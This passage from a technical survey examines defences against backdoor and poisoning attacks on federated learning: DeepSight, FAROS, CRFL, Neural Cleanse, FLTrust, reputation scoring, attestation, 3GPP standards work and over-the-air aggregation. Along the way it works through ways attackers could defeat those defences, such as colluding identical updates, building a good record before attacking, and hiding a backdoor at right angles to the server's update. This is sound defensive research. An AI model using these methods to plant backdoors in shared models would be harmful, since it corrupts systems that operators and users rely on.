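*DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) has the server check which parts of each submitted model's output layer changed, because training that concentrates on the attacker's class changes fewer parts than training on many classes. The server also feeds random inputs to the models and groups those that respond similarly, which suggests that their clients have similar data. It then discards groups in which too many models seem to come from narrow training data. This assumes that poisoned data are less varied than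 honest data. But an attacker can add more ordinary examples to the poisoned data, and an honest sensor that records only one kind of event may look suspicious.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, a paper from January 2026, try to expose backdoors that make only small changes. The server rescales the updates and raises the size of each parameter's change to a power, φ, keeping its sign. If two values are 0.9 and 0.1, the first is 9 times the second. With φ = 2 they become 0.81 and 0.01, and the ratio grows to 81. The server sets

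φ = 1 + (φ_max − 1) × e^(−kD),

where D measures how much the clients' directions vary and k controls how quickly φ falls as D rises. When clients agree closely, the server magnifies small differences. When they vary widely, it magnifies less, to avoid discarding honest clients with unusual data. It then takes a core group with the smallest total distance to all the other clients and keeps a fixed number of clients closest to that group's average.

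In the paper's main table, for 200 clients with 20 per round, FAROS kept the success rates of three existing attacks between 0.5% and 3.8%, compared with 1.6% to 16.1% for its predecessor, Scope. The improvement is uncertain because the paper's text gives 4.67% and 5.78% for two results that the table lists as 2.67% and 3.78%. None of the attacks was designed to defeat FAROS.

FAROS treats similarity between updates as evidence of honesty, so an attacker might fill its core group with malicious clients by having them send identical updates. Suppose 8 of 20 clients send the same malicious update and any two different updates are 0.9 apart. Each malicious client's total distance to the others is 12 × 0.9 = 10.8, while each honest client's is 19 × 0.9 = 17.1. A core group of up to eight clients, chosen for the smallest total distances, would then be entirely malicious. FoolsGold would give those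 eight clients no weight because it treats similarity as evidence of an attack.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that an attack within stated limits cannot change a prediction. In *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the server clips the shared model and adds noise in each round. To classify an input, it takes a vote among many noisy copies of the final model. The certificate guarantees that the vote would have had the same result without the attack, as long as the attack stays within limits on the number of malicious clients, the share of their data they poison, how much they scale their updates, and the size of the trigger.

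A simplified calculation shows how small such an attack may have to be. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of noisy copies that vote for the winner and the runner-up, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. The winner cannot change if the attack moved the shared model by less than

(σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.01 and the votes are 99% and 1%, the limit is about 0.023. In the clipping example, one malicious client moved the model by 0.1 in a single round, more than four times this limit. Noise ten times as strong would raise the limit to 0.23 if the votes stayed the same, but it would also make the model less accurate.

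CRFL's experiments used logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. Its certificate also doesn't show whether the prediction is correct. Nguyen and colleagues prove that FLAME's filtering and clipping reduce the noise needed, but only for linear models. They rely on experiments for neural networks.

### Reconstructing a trigger and retraining

A server can also look for a backdoor in the shared model. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every picture to a given class. For each class it minimises

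(classification error with the patch) + λ × (size of the patch),

where λ sets the importance of a small patch. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, that patch is probably close to a real trigger. Suppose the typical patch covers 100 pixels, half of the classes lie within 10 pixels of that, and one class needs only 9 pixels. On the method's scale, this class is 91 / (1.48 × 10) ≈ 6 units below the median, well beyond the usual alarm level of 2. To repair the model, the server puts the patch on clean pictures and retrains with the correct labels.

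This method suits small, fixed patches. It is less useful against a semantic backdoor such as "green cars are birds", which has no patch to reconstruct. It is also less effective against a trigger whose pieces are placed in the corners of a picture. The server also needs clean data, which it does not normally have in federated learning.

Pruning removes parts of the neural network that ordinary inputs rarely activate. It assumes that the backdoor and the main task use different parts. An attacker can train the backdoor into parts that the main task needs, so that removing it damages the model. Without data of its own, the server would have to ask clients which parts their data activates, and malicious clients could lie.

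Fine-tuning is simpler, since the server only has to continue training on a small clean dataset. Fenaux and colleagues adapted super-fine-tuning, which varies the learning rate to remove a backdoor. The high rates it requires often destroyed federated models, so the team limited the size of each step. Their version removed an ordinary backdoor planted by one client in 20. When that client scaled up its updates to embed the backdoor more deeply, the backdoor still worked 87.5% of the time after fine-tuning.

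### Waiting for honest training to erase it

Backdoors often fade as honest clients continue training, although some persist for hundreds of rounds. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (July 2026), Seddik, Souihi and colleagues studied whether a model's owner could rely on this fading. In their system, the owner picks one trainer at a time, and only that trainer updates the model.

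They model the process as a contest. The attacker needs τ malicious steps to plant the backdoor, and π + 1 honest steps in a row erase it. If q is the probability of picking an honest trainer and p = 1 − q, an active backdoor lasts on average

(1 − q^(π+1)) / (p × q^(π+1))

steps. In their experiment with an 18-layer network and small colour photographs, τ was 2 and π was 27. If half of the trainers are malicious, the formula gives more than 500 million steps. With 1% malicious it gives about 32, and the backdoor is active between 0.3% and 25% of the time, depending on whether honest steps also undo a partly planted backdoor.

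Consistent with the pessimistic forecast, honest training alone left the attack with a 99.5% success rate in the experiment, where half of the 100 trainers were malicious. Seddik and colleagues then had the owner check a random 10% of steps and pick trainers less often after catching them. The attack's success rate fell to 7.2%, clean accuracy stayed at 80%, and the checks added 2.8% to the running time.

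This matches federated learning only in part. Federated averaging dilutes each malicious update with honest ones from the same round, which should help the defender. But the checks depend on the owner being able to verify training steps, and in federated learning the data needed for this stay on the clients. Seddik and colleagues also simulated the checking tool, assuming it would catch 90% of malicious steps. Their attacker does not know when training will end, so it cannot save its poisoned updates for the last few rounds.

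### Combining a filter with a repair

Fenaux and colleagues use one quantity, δ, to explain why single defences fail. It is the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Filters and robust rules, which they call the anvil, stop attacks with δ above some value δ₁. Repair, which they call the hammer, removes backdoors with δ below some value δ₂. If δ₁ is 3 and δ₂ is 2, an attack with δ = 2.5 survives both. If δ₂ were 4 instead, no attack would survive. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences leaves no gap between δ₂ and δ₁.

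FLAME has three steps but no repair of this kind, so the theory predicts that a careful attacker can defeat it. To test such predictions, Fenaux and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the server's rule, its settings and every honest update in the round before sending anything. Against Krum, for example, the attacker sends

α × (average malicious update) + (1 − α) × (average honest update)

and searches for the largest α at which Krum still selects the result.

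They designed attacks on 13 defences and tested seven of them on small colour photographs, with an 18-layer network and 20 clients. Four or fewer malicious clients were enough to defeat each of the seven. They then added fine-tuning to six of the defences. For this, the server had 2,000 clean images, which was 4% of the training data and slightly less than the average client held. A defence counted as broken if the attack success rate reached about 50%. They tried up to eight malicious clients, and the last two columns give the results with eight for any defence that eight did not break.

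| First defence | Clients needed to break it alone | Clients needed after adding fine-tuning | Attack success rate with fine-tuning (%) | Clean accuracy with fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9 | 83.5 |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 2 | 84.7 | 79.1 |

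Multi-Metrics keeps the 30% of updates that score best on three measures of distance. The sixth defence, a repeated version of the median of group averages, also failed with two malicious clients. The three successful combinations also worked on more skewed photograph data (α = 0.5) and on handwritten digits, with success rates of 12% to 38%.

The results support combining a filter with a repair, since fine-tuning and all three filters had each failed on their own. But a success rate of 35.5% could still be dangerous if the trigger is a sticker on a stop sign. The evidence for the conjecture is also weaker than Fenaux and colleagues suggest. They argue that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on that filter plus fine-tuning, and their tests of the combinations appear to rely on this. The argument assumes that distance alone determines how hard a backdoor is to remove, but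 experiments on persistence suggest that it also matters which parameters the attacker changes. An attacker could simulate the fine-tuning and train a backdoor to survive it at the same distance.

In other respects the test is harsher than real conditions. An attacker would rarely see every honest update before sending its own, unless it had compromised the server. In a big fleet, even one client in 20 would be a large share for an attacker to control.

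### What an IoT server could run

The table compares the accuracy lost, in percentage points, with plain averaging under the same attack. The figures come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Defence | What the server needs besides the updates | Loss on photographs | Loss on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | A length limit | None | Almost none on digits |
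| Clipping with noise | A length limit and a noise level | 4 to 16 | 18 on IoT traffic |
| FoolsGold | A running total for each client | 38 | 1 on IoT traffic |
| FLAME | A noise setting | 0 to 5 | 0.2 on IoT traffic |
| FAROS | The number of clients to keep | 0.1 to 2.3 | Up to 0.6 on digits |
| Filter plus fine-tuning | A clean dataset and time to train | 5 to 10 | No comparison available |

Almost any server can run norm clipping, since it takes one length calculation per update. FLAME is practical for a small group of clients. For example, the IoT traffic model of Nguyen and colleagues has about 507,000 parameters, or 2 megabytes in the usual 32-bit format, so 100 updates take up about 200 megabytes, which a server at a base station could store and compare.

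FLAME and FoolsGold are harder to use in large rounds because they compare every pair of clients. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) lists these comparisons and the memory needed to store models as obstacles to using FoolsGold at scale. Fung and colleagues' unoptimised version of FoolsGold took up to 1.5 seconds for 50 clients. At the same rate per pair, 5,000 clients would take up to about four hours.

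In *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues avoid these comparisons by measuring only how closely each client's model agrees with the current shared model. The server groups clients by this measure, picks models near the middle of the main group, and trains a new shared model to imitate their combined answers. They report that several recent attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time, with accuracy above 80%. But two models can agree equally well with the shared model and still differ from it in opposite ways, which a single number cannot show. The server also needs unlabelled public data for the imitation step, and there may be none that resemble an operator's own sensor readings.

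In a tiered network, the edge servers have to filter the clients' updates, because the cloud receives only averages of them. An edge server with ten clients can easily do the calculations, but it has few updates to compare. If its clients are cameras at ten different junctions, there may be no majority of similar updates.

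## Grounds for trusting a device

An edge server may have too few similar updates to compare, so it needs other grounds for accepting or rejecting a device's update. It can check the device's identity, its software, its behavior in earlier rounds, and how well its update agrees with data that is already trusted.

A vibration sensor on a water pump might belong to a fleet that trains a shared model of normal pump vibration. The model raises an alarm when a bearing starts to fail. Even if the operator registered the sensor properly, an attacker could later gain access to it. The attacker could then install a program that reverses every update, or leave the software alone and clamp a small motor to the pump. Running the motor for a few minutes a day would imitate a failing bearing until the model treated that vibration as normal.

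| Ground for trust | Altered software reverses updates | Software is intact, vibration is false |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Misses it | Misses it |
| Software | Catches it, if the check covers the training program | Misses it |
| Record | Catches it after several rounds | Misses it if the updates look ordinary |
| Reference data | Gives the update no weight | May reduce the update's weight |

An identity check fails in both columns because the operator did register this sensor. It does stop an attacker who has no registered device, and it makes Sybil identities expensive if every client needs its own SIM.

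### Identity in the 5G core

The 5G core has a procedure for authorising federated learning between instances of the NWDAF, its analytics function. One instance acts as the server, and the clients are other instances rather than sensors.

3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (2023) lists threats to both sides. A client that joins the wrong federation could waste its computing resources and reveal sensitive data through the model it returns. A client that joins without the server's authorisation could damage the shared model or obtain information it should not have. The study recommends a procedure that works roughly as follows:

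1. Each NWDAF registers with the Network Repository Function (NRF), a directory of the core's functions that also issues access permits. It lists the kinds of analysis it supports, each with an Analytics ID, and whether it can act as a client or a server.
2. Each client also registers which vendors' equipment it can work with for each Analytics ID.
3. The server looks up suitable clients in the directory and asks the NRF for permission to include them in training for one Analytics ID.
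4. If the server is entitled to do so, the NRF issues an access token, a digital permit that names the Analytics ID.
5. The server sends the token with its request, and the client verifies it before training.

A server with a token for forecasting congestion therefore cannot use it to make the same clients train a model of subscribers' movements.

These checks protect the client better than the server. The client receives a token that shows the server is entitled to its help, but the server receives no equivalent proof about the client. 3GPP calls the client's authorisation "implicit", because a client can join only if the server selects it. A compromised client that is still registered would appear in the directory like any other, so the server would have no reason to avoid it.

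The same study covers network functions that misbehave after the network has authenticated them. Its examples include failed attempts to access other functions, unusually heavy use of computing resources and floods of messages. A poisoned update need not cause any of these, since it can be a list of numbers of the usual length that arrives at the expected time. The study left the choice of detection method to whoever builds the system, and 3GPP later decided not to write binding specifications on this issue.

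An NWDAF can also send a poisoned update without being compromised. If it trains on records that attackers have falsified, such as the invented movements Al Atiiq and colleagues simulated, its update is harmful even though its credentials are valid and its software is intact.

### Learning with outside companies

A later study for Release 19 of the 5G standards considers using vertical federated learning to train models with application functions, which can belong to companies outside the operator's network. In vertical federated learning, participants hold different information about the same users. For example, a mobile operator might know which base stations a vehicle connects to, while a navigation company knows its route. Together they could train a better traffic model than either could alone.

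The participants must first identify the users they have in common, which could reveal device identities. They then exchange intermediate results, such as gradients. The November 2024 draft of 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of Core Network Enhanced Support for AIML* calls for authorising all participants, protecting privacy while they match users, and protecting the exchanged data against eavesdropping, tampering and replay. Either side may act as the server, so an outside company could run the federation with the operator as a client.

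Protection against tampering covers results only after a participant sends them. If the navigation company trains on false routes, its results are wrong even though they reach the operator unaltered.

Vertical learning also makes other defences harder to use. Robust aggregation and most backdoor filters compare several clients' updates to the same parameters. In vertical learning, each participant trains its own part of the model on its own kind of data, so the updates may not be comparable. With only two participants, there is also no majority. The operator has to rely more on identity and contracts, although neither shows whether the other company's data are true.

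ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, published a technical report on AI security in telecommunications, TR 104 051, in 2025. Like the 3GPP studies, it is informative and does not bind operators or manufacturers.

### AI in the 6G security study

SA3, the 3GPP working group responsible for security, is studying what 6G will need. The February 2026 draft of 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026) lists seven areas:

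- the overall security architecture
- the radio network
- communication between devices and the core
- the core network and roaming
- authentication of subscribers
- access for outside applications
- data collection for security monitoring

None of the seven areas is AI. Huawei and Lenovo suggested an AI area in October 2025, in 3GPP's *Adding Security area for AI/ML security* (2025). Fourteen organisations, including Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei, backed a new version in February 2026. That version, 3GPP's *SA#NEW- AI Security* (2026), would have covered the security and privacy of whatever AI mechanisms other 3GPP groups define for 6G.

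3GPP's *Tdoc List* (2026) records that SA3 "noted" the proposal at its February meeting, meaning that it took note of it without approving it. SA3 approved the area on data collection for security monitoring at the same meeting, but did not get to proposals for separate areas on sensing and on cellular IoT.

The decision was probably more about timing than opposition to the subject. Several of the largest equipment makers supported the proposal, and the AI mechanisms it would have covered did not exist yet. SA3 can still approve a revised version. In April, Ericsson wrote in *Designing 6G security* that it still expected the group to define security standards for AI systems in 6G.

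Members also disagreed about whether to keep the study's annex on the attackers it covers. Ten organisations wanted to remove it and nine wanted to keep it. The meeting asked Ericsson to prepare an example before SA3 decided. The annex matters for federated learning because a procedure designed to block outsiders may offer no protection against an authorised client that turns malicious.

A similar dispute arose in a 5G study of base stations that connect to the core over a radio link. Nokia and Samsung had the minutes record that other companies objected to their proposals on detecting compromised stations, even though such detection was within the study's agreed scope. Ericsson considered one detection proposal a matter for implementers. Standards may therefore continue to specify who can take part in training and leave operators and manufacturers to detect participants that misbehave.

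*Shaping the Future of Connectivity* (Kheirkhah, 2026) lists federated learning among the topics of the separate, ongoing 6G architecture study, along with compatibility with the AI functions of 5G. The NWDAF procedure could therefore remain in use for some time. One option under discussion is to put AI in its own domain. 3GPP would then also need new interfaces between that domain and the rest of the core, and might have to authorise clients differently.

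The architecture group has also approved principles for operator control. Kheirkhah describes them as a safety gate that every AI-driven network action must pass through, whichever architecture 3GPP chooses. Operators could override AI in a single function or across the network, and fall back on other methods when AI performs badly. These controls would help against an untargeted attack, but less against a backdoor, because the operator would have no reason to switch the model off.

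Ericsson also expects 6G to apply "Zero Trust" principles more systematically. These principles assume that an attacker may already be inside the network, so the network verifies every attempt to access a valuable resource. Zero Trust could stop a compromised pump sensor from reaching a billing database. But the sensor is allowed to send updates to the training server, so a poisoned update would pass the access check.

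### Proof of the software

Remote attestation lets a server check which software a device has loaded. It relies on a protected part of the device's chip that holds a signing key and that ordinary programs cannot alter. A typical check has four steps:

1. As the device starts, it computes a fingerprint of each program before running it. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
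2. The server sends the device a new random number, which prevents it from reusing an old answer.
3. The protected part of the chip signs the random number together with the fingerprints.
4. The server verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.

If an attacker has installed a program that reverses updates, the program's fingerprint will not match and the server can reject the sensor. The check has to include the training program, because a genuine operating system can run a malicious one. The check covers software only as the device loaded it, so an attacker who exploits a bug in an approved program can change its behavior in memory without changing its fingerprint.

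A trusted execution environment reduces this risk. It is an area of the processor that isolates a program and its data from everything else on the device, including the operating system. If the training program runs there and signs each update, the server can verify that approved software computed the update from the data the program received. The program can also report how many examples it used, so the client cannot exaggerate the number. However, researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by measuring timing or power use, and an attacker who steals a sensor can take as long as necessary to try this.

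Neither technique detects the motor clamped to the pump. The pump housing does vibrate, the sensor measures the vibration accurately, and the approved program trains on it correctly. A protected connection between the sensor and the processor would stop malware from replacing the readings, but the sensor would still pick up the false vibration. The operator needs a separate measurement of the same pump to discover it. For example, a failing bearing also tends to produce heat, so an unchanged temperature would be a reason for suspicion, and the attacker would have to heat the pump as well to avoid it.

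Attestation is still useful because it can force an attacker to poison data instead of updates. In the word-prediction experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, data poisoning alone needed at least 50 times as many malicious clients as scaled updates to achieve a similar effect. If the same ratio held elsewhere, attestation would increase the number of devices an attacker needs by the same factor. The benefit disappears if even a few clients can join without attestation, since the attacker can use those. The benefit is also smaller against attacks that don't need to alter an update, such as the one by Nguyen and colleagues on home gateways.

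Many small devices can support attestation but cannot run training in a protected environment. The security chips found in laptops may be too expensive for a cheap sensor, but there are simpler designs such as DICE, which derives a device's key from a secret in the chip and a hash of the first program the device loads. Many newer microcontrollers also have a protected area in their main processor.

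Memory is a bigger obstacle. The IoT traffic model of Nguyen and colleagues takes up 2 megabytes, and training it requires at least another 2 megabytes for the gradients. Many microcontrollers have less than 1 megabyte of working memory. If a sensor has too little memory, a gateway can train on its readings, but the server then needs proof of what software the gateway is running, and the gateway needs the same proof from the sensor.

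Attestation can also exclude honest devices. Suppose a tenth of the sensors miss a software update because they are asleep. If the server rejects the old version, it loses a tenth of its clients. If it accepts the old version, it lets in devices with a flaw that attackers may know about. The operator can fix this by updating the sensors, but has no way to make an honest device with unusual data look ordinary.

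### Reputation across rounds

A server can also judge a client by its record. It gives each update a score, s, between 0 for suspicious and 1 for normal, and combines the scores into a reputation, r. A common way to do this is

r(new) = β × r(old) + (1 − β) × s,

where β sets how much the past counts. The server then weights the client's next update by its reputation or excludes clients whose reputation is too low.

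Suppose β is 0.9 and the pump sensor starts with a reputation of 0.5. It needs 16 perfect scores to get above 0.9. If the server selects 1% of the fleet in each round, this takes about 1,600 rounds, so most clients in a big fleet would never build much of a record. Reputation is better suited to small groups, such as base stations that take part in every round.

*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025), a method designed for 5G and edge networks, combines a running reputation score with a test for updates that lie unusually far from the others. Its accuracy was 98.66% on a private 5G dataset with more than three million records, compared with 84.77% using only the distance test and 78.52% using only the reputation score. This suggests a reputation score works better alongside a filter than in place of one. But a model can be accurate and still contain a backdoor, and other researchers cannot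 repeat the test without the private data.

### The attacker who behaves well first

An attacker can let a compromised sensor train honestly until its reputation is close to 1. If β = 0.9 and every malicious update scores 0, the reputation then falls to 0.9 after the first attack, 0.81 after the second and below 0.5 after the seventh. If the server excludes clients below 0.5, the attacker gets seven malicious updates into the average, with a combined weight of about 5.2 full updates. A model replacement attack needs only one malicious update if the server does not also limit the update's length.

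With a lower β, the attacker loses reputation faster, but so do honest clients that score badly. At β = 0.5, a single score of 0 halves a perfect reputation, and an honest pump sensor could get that score on the day an engineer replaces the pump.

MB-Weight is a Markov-Bayesian method for weighting clients. Bayesian methods treat trust as a probability and revise it after each observation, while a Markov model allows a client to change state between rounds. The Markov model is important when an attacker behaves well at first, as the following simple example shows without using MB-Weight's own formulas.

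Suppose 1% of sensors are compromised at the start, and that an honest sensor gets a bad score in 10% of rounds and a compromised one in 60%. Each bad score multiplies the odds that a sensor is compromised by 6, and each good score multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

If the server assumes that sensors never change, 50 good scores in a row make it almost certain that a sensor is honest. It would then take 26 consecutive bad scores before the server considered that sensor more likely compromised than not. If the server instead assumes that any honest sensor has a 1% chance of being taken over between rounds, the estimated probability that the sensor is compromised never falls much below 1%, however long it behaves well. Three bad scores in a row then raise that probability to about 82%.

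The quicker reaction also makes the server more likely to treat honest devices as compromised. Bad scores on an IoT network are unlikely to be independent. If they were, an honest sensor would get three in a row only once in 1,000 sets of three rounds. But a vehicle that drives through snow for a week may send unusual updates throughout, and the server would soon treat it as compromised.

No method of combining scores helps if the scores are wrong. In the experiment by Zhuang and colleagues, FLAME accepted malicious updates more often than honest ones. If a server scored each accepted update as 1 and each rejected one as 0, malicious clients would have an average reputation of 0.93 and honest clients 0.59. Using these reputations would strengthen the attack, because the server would trust malicious clients more than honest ones.

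An attacker may also be able to escape a bad record by abandoning the client and registering a new one, which starts with a reputation of 0.5. Tying records to SIMs makes this more expensive. The server also has to see each client's update to score it, which it can't do if the updates are combined over the air or under encryption first.

### Changing the participants

A moving-target defence changes a system regularly so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. One such defence for federated learning, simulated with a 6G radio model, changes which devices participate, based on their network traffic. This traffic is separate from the model updates, so it may reveal malware that searches for other devices or contacts a command server even if the device's updates look normal.

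Client selection reduces the attacker's average share of updates only if it excludes malicious clients at a higher rate than honest ones, so rotating clients at random would not reduce it. Suppose 10 of 100 sensors are malicious, and a traffic check excludes half of the malicious sensors and a fifth of the honest ones. The check removes 5 malicious and 18 honest sensors. That leaves 5 malicious and 72 honest, so the attacker's share falls from 10% to 6.5%.

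Frequent, unpredictable changes could be more effective against attacks that rely on steady participation. These include Neurotoxin and Chameleon, as originally tested, and the coordinated attack by Alharbi, Guo and Yu. Such changes would not affect an attack that needs only one update.

The traffic check misses the clamped motor because the sensor sends the same number of messages as before. It would also detect little in XFED clients, which don't communicate with one another. But a sensor on a pump that is really breaking down may suddenly send many alarms. If the server excludes it for unusual traffic, the model loses some of the most useful data in the fleet.

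A 6G radio model can make the simulated delays and losses more realistic, but it doesn't establish how infected IoT devices will behave. The defence depends on infected devices' traffic differing from that of honest devices, and an attacker who knows about the check can try to keep the difference small.

### Reference data and FLTrust

The fourth ground for trust is agreement with data that the server has collected itself. FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues introduced in a 2021 paper, uses a small trusted set called a root dataset. In each round the server does the following:

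1. It trains the current model on the root dataset, as a client would, to get its own update, g₀.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between g₀ and each client's update, gᵢ. This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
3. It uses the similarity as the client's trust score, Tᵢ, but sets negative scores to zero.
4. It rescales every client's update to the length of g₀.
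5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

The result is

(sum of Tᵢ × gᵢ × ‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) / (sum of Tᵢ).

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (3, 4), which has length 5. Five pump sensors send updates.

| Sensor | Update | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, ordinary pump | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
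| Honest, ordinary pump | (0, 10) | 0.80 | 0.80 | (0, 5) |
| Honest, unusual pump | (8, −6) | 0 | 0 | (4, −3) |
| Malicious, reversed update | (−30, −40) | −1 | 0 | (−3, −4) |
| Malicious, careful attacker | (50, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | (5, 0) |

Plain averaging would give (6.4, −6.6), which moves the second parameter in the wrong direction. FLTrust removes the reversed update completely and shortens the careful attacker's update to a tenth of its length, giving about (2.9, 2.9). The careful attacker still has some influence on the result, which would otherwise have been about (2.2, 3.9), but the honest sensor on the unusual pump has no influence.

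FLTrust does not need an honest majority, because it compares each client's update with the server's, not with other clients' updates. Cao and colleagues reported that with fewer than 100 root examples and 40% to 60% of clients attacking, FLTrust could train models as good as those from plain averaging with no attack. A dataset this small would not be enough to train a good model by itself, but it only has to indicate the general direction of learning, while the clients supply the detail. Mouri and colleagues found that FLTrust was the best defence they tested against XFED when the server can collect trusted data.

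### A backdoor at right angles

FLTrust is less convincing against backdoors. The root dataset contains no triggers, so the server's update gives no information about how the model should respond to them. An attacker can combine a part that agrees with the server's update with a backdoor part at right angles to it. If the backdoor part is k times as long as the other, the trust score is

1 / √(1 + k²).

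After rescaling, the backdoor part is k / √(1 + k²) times as long as g₀. The attacker's influence in the backdoor direction is this factor multiplied by the trust score, which gives k / (1 + k²). The influence is largest when k is 1, where the trust score is 0.71 and the influence is 0.5.

How much this matters depends on the honest clients' scores. In a model with many parameters, honest updates can point in quite different directions, which lowers their similarity to the server's. Suppose 99 honest clients have an average score of 0.2 and there is one attacker. The total score is about 20.5, so the attacker moves the model in the backdoor direction by 0.5/20.5, or 2.4% of the length of g₀, in each round. If the server gave all the rescaled updates equal weight, the attacker could move it by at most 1%. FLTrust would more than double the attacker's influence in this case, because the attacker's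 update is more similar to the server's than most honest updates are.

The attacker has to estimate the server's update to do this well. The change in the shared model between rounds and honest training on the attacker's own data both give some indication of it. The cap on update length still limits the damage in any one round, which fits the weak backdoor that Lian and colleagues found under FLTrust, but it can build up if the same attacker takes part in many rounds.

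### Collecting a representative root dataset

The root dataset determines which clients the server trusts, so it has to represent the fleet. Suppose one type of pump supplies 1% of the data. A random sample of 100 examples will contain none from that type about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The server's update then reflects only the other pumps, and honest sensors on the missing type may get low trust scores.

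Random sampling is also hard to arrange, because the server does not have the clients' data. An operator would more likely collect examples from a few guarded pumps near its offices. Those pumps may be newer, better maintained and less exposed to frost than the rest. A fleet with 50 types of pump has 200 combinations of pump type and season, so 100 examples would miss at least half of them. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust tolerated some bias in the root dataset but performed worse as the bias grew.

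The operator also has to replace the dataset regularly as equipment ages. If the server still uses recordings from new pumps after five years, it may treat every honest sensor trained on the sound of older pumps as untrustworthy. Collecting new recordings gives an attacker another opportunity, because a motor clamped to a guarded pump would corrupt the data the server uses to evaluate all the other devices. The operator therefore has to protect the places where it collects reference data as well as the server that stores it.

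Reference data can also help with the false vibration if it includes recordings of failing bearings. After each round, the operator can run the shared model on these recordings and check that it still raises the alarm. This check doesn't require judging any single client. It would expose the attack in the pump example, as long as the recordings include the kind of failure that the attacker imitates.

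The work of collecting reference data grows with the number of servers that filter updates. If a network has 1,000 edge servers and each needs 100 local examples, the operator has to collect 100,000. One dataset for the whole network would take much less work to collect, but each edge server would then evaluate its clients using data from conditions elsewhere. A sensor in the mountains might lose influence because most of the reference pumps are on the coast.

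## When the server sees only the sum of updates

FLTrust compares each client's update with the server's own, and a reputation system scores each update to determine how far to trust its sender. Krum, the median, FoolsGold and FLAME also need the individual updates, so none of these defenses works in its usual form if the server receives only a sum. Over-the-air aggregation hides individual updates as a side effect of saving radio time, and secure aggregation hides them to protect the clients' data.

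A server that sees only the sum of updates can still defend the model by checking a device's identity and software, testing the shared model on reference data and fine-tuning the finished model. However, it can no longer trace a bad result to one client.

### How signals add up in the air

Devices normally send their updates in separate time slots or on separate frequencies, so 1,000 devices need 1,000 times as much radio capacity as one. In over-the-air aggregation, they all transmit at the same time on the same frequency. Each device encodes the change in a parameter as the strength of its signal, and the receiver picks up the sum of these signals. The radio time needed then depends on the number of parameters but not on the number of devices.

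Every signal weakens on its way to the receiver by a factor called the channel gain, which differs from device to device. If device k transmits the signal xₖ, the server receives

y = h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + … + h_K x_K + z,

where hₖ is the device's channel gain and z is noise. To make all updates count equally, each device corrects for its own channel by transmitting

xₖ = c × uₖ / hₖ,

where uₖ is its update and c is a common level for all devices. The gains cancel, which leaves

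y = c × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_K) + z.

The server divides this by c × K to get the average update plus a little noise.

A device with a weak channel has to transmit at high power to reach the common level c. Its hardware limits that power, so either c must be low enough for the weakest device, or devices with very weak channels must skip that round. The devices also need to transmit in sync and have estimates of their own channel gains. The experiments described here all simulate the radio channel, and most assume that these estimates are exact.

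### Ignoring the power rule

The server cannot tell from the sum whether a device followed the rule. *BEV-SGD* (Fan, Wang et al., 2021) derives the strongest untargeted attack for devices with IID data. In this attack, the malicious device computes an honest update, reverses its sign and transmits it at full power.

Suppose ten devices all have the same update, u, and each can transmit it at a strength of at most 1. The weakest channel has a gain of 0.2, so the common level c is 0.2. Two malicious devices have gains of 1 and send −u at full strength. The eight honest devices contribute 8 × 0.2u = 1.6u, and the attackers contribute −2u. The server receives −0.4u and divides by 10 × 0.2, which gives −0.2u, so the model moves backwards. With one attacker, the result would be 0.4u, and the model would still improve, but at less than half the normal speed.

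The power limit bounds the harm each attacker can do. In this example, an attacker counts as much as five honest devices, and no more, because its gain is five times the common level. By contrast, a device that sends its update as a digital message can put any number in it. The power limit therefore works much like norm clipping, except that a stronger transmitter or a position beside the base station raises the bound. Fan and colleagues point out that a single attacker with enough power, or a good enough channel, can stop the model from learning.

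Their defence, best effort voting, has honest devices transmit at full power too. If the eight honest devices have an average gain of 0.6, they contribute 4.8u against the attackers' −2u, and the model moves in the right direction. With equal power and similar channels, this method can tolerate attackers up to half of all devices. Under the usual power rule, the paper's convergence condition limits the number of attackers among K devices to

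K / (1 + ½√(πK)),

although the simplified formula that the paper prints leaves out the ½. The limit is 2 attackers among 10 devices, 10 among 100 and 34 among 1,000. The tolerable share shrinks because a larger fleet is more likely to include a device with a very weak channel, and all the honest devices turn their power down to match it. Silencing the weakest devices would reduce this problem.

In a simulation with ten devices and handwritten digits, one attacker with the best channel defeated the usual power rule but not best effort voting. The outcome was the same with four attackers on randomly chosen channels, although training under best effort voting was slower. With no attacker, transmitting at full power reduced accuracy by about 2%. Transmitting at full power also gives more influence to devices with good channels. This does little harm when all devices have similar data, as they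 did in this test, but on a real IoT network it would favour the conditions near the base station.

### Groups in separate time slots

*Over-The-Air Federated Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Sifaou and Li, 2022) gives the server several sums to compare instead of one. In each round, the server randomly divides the devices into groups, and each group transmits in its own time slot. The server computes an average for each group and takes the geometric median of these averages. A malicious device can corrupt only its own group's average, so the method works as long as there are fewer than half as many malicious devices as groups.

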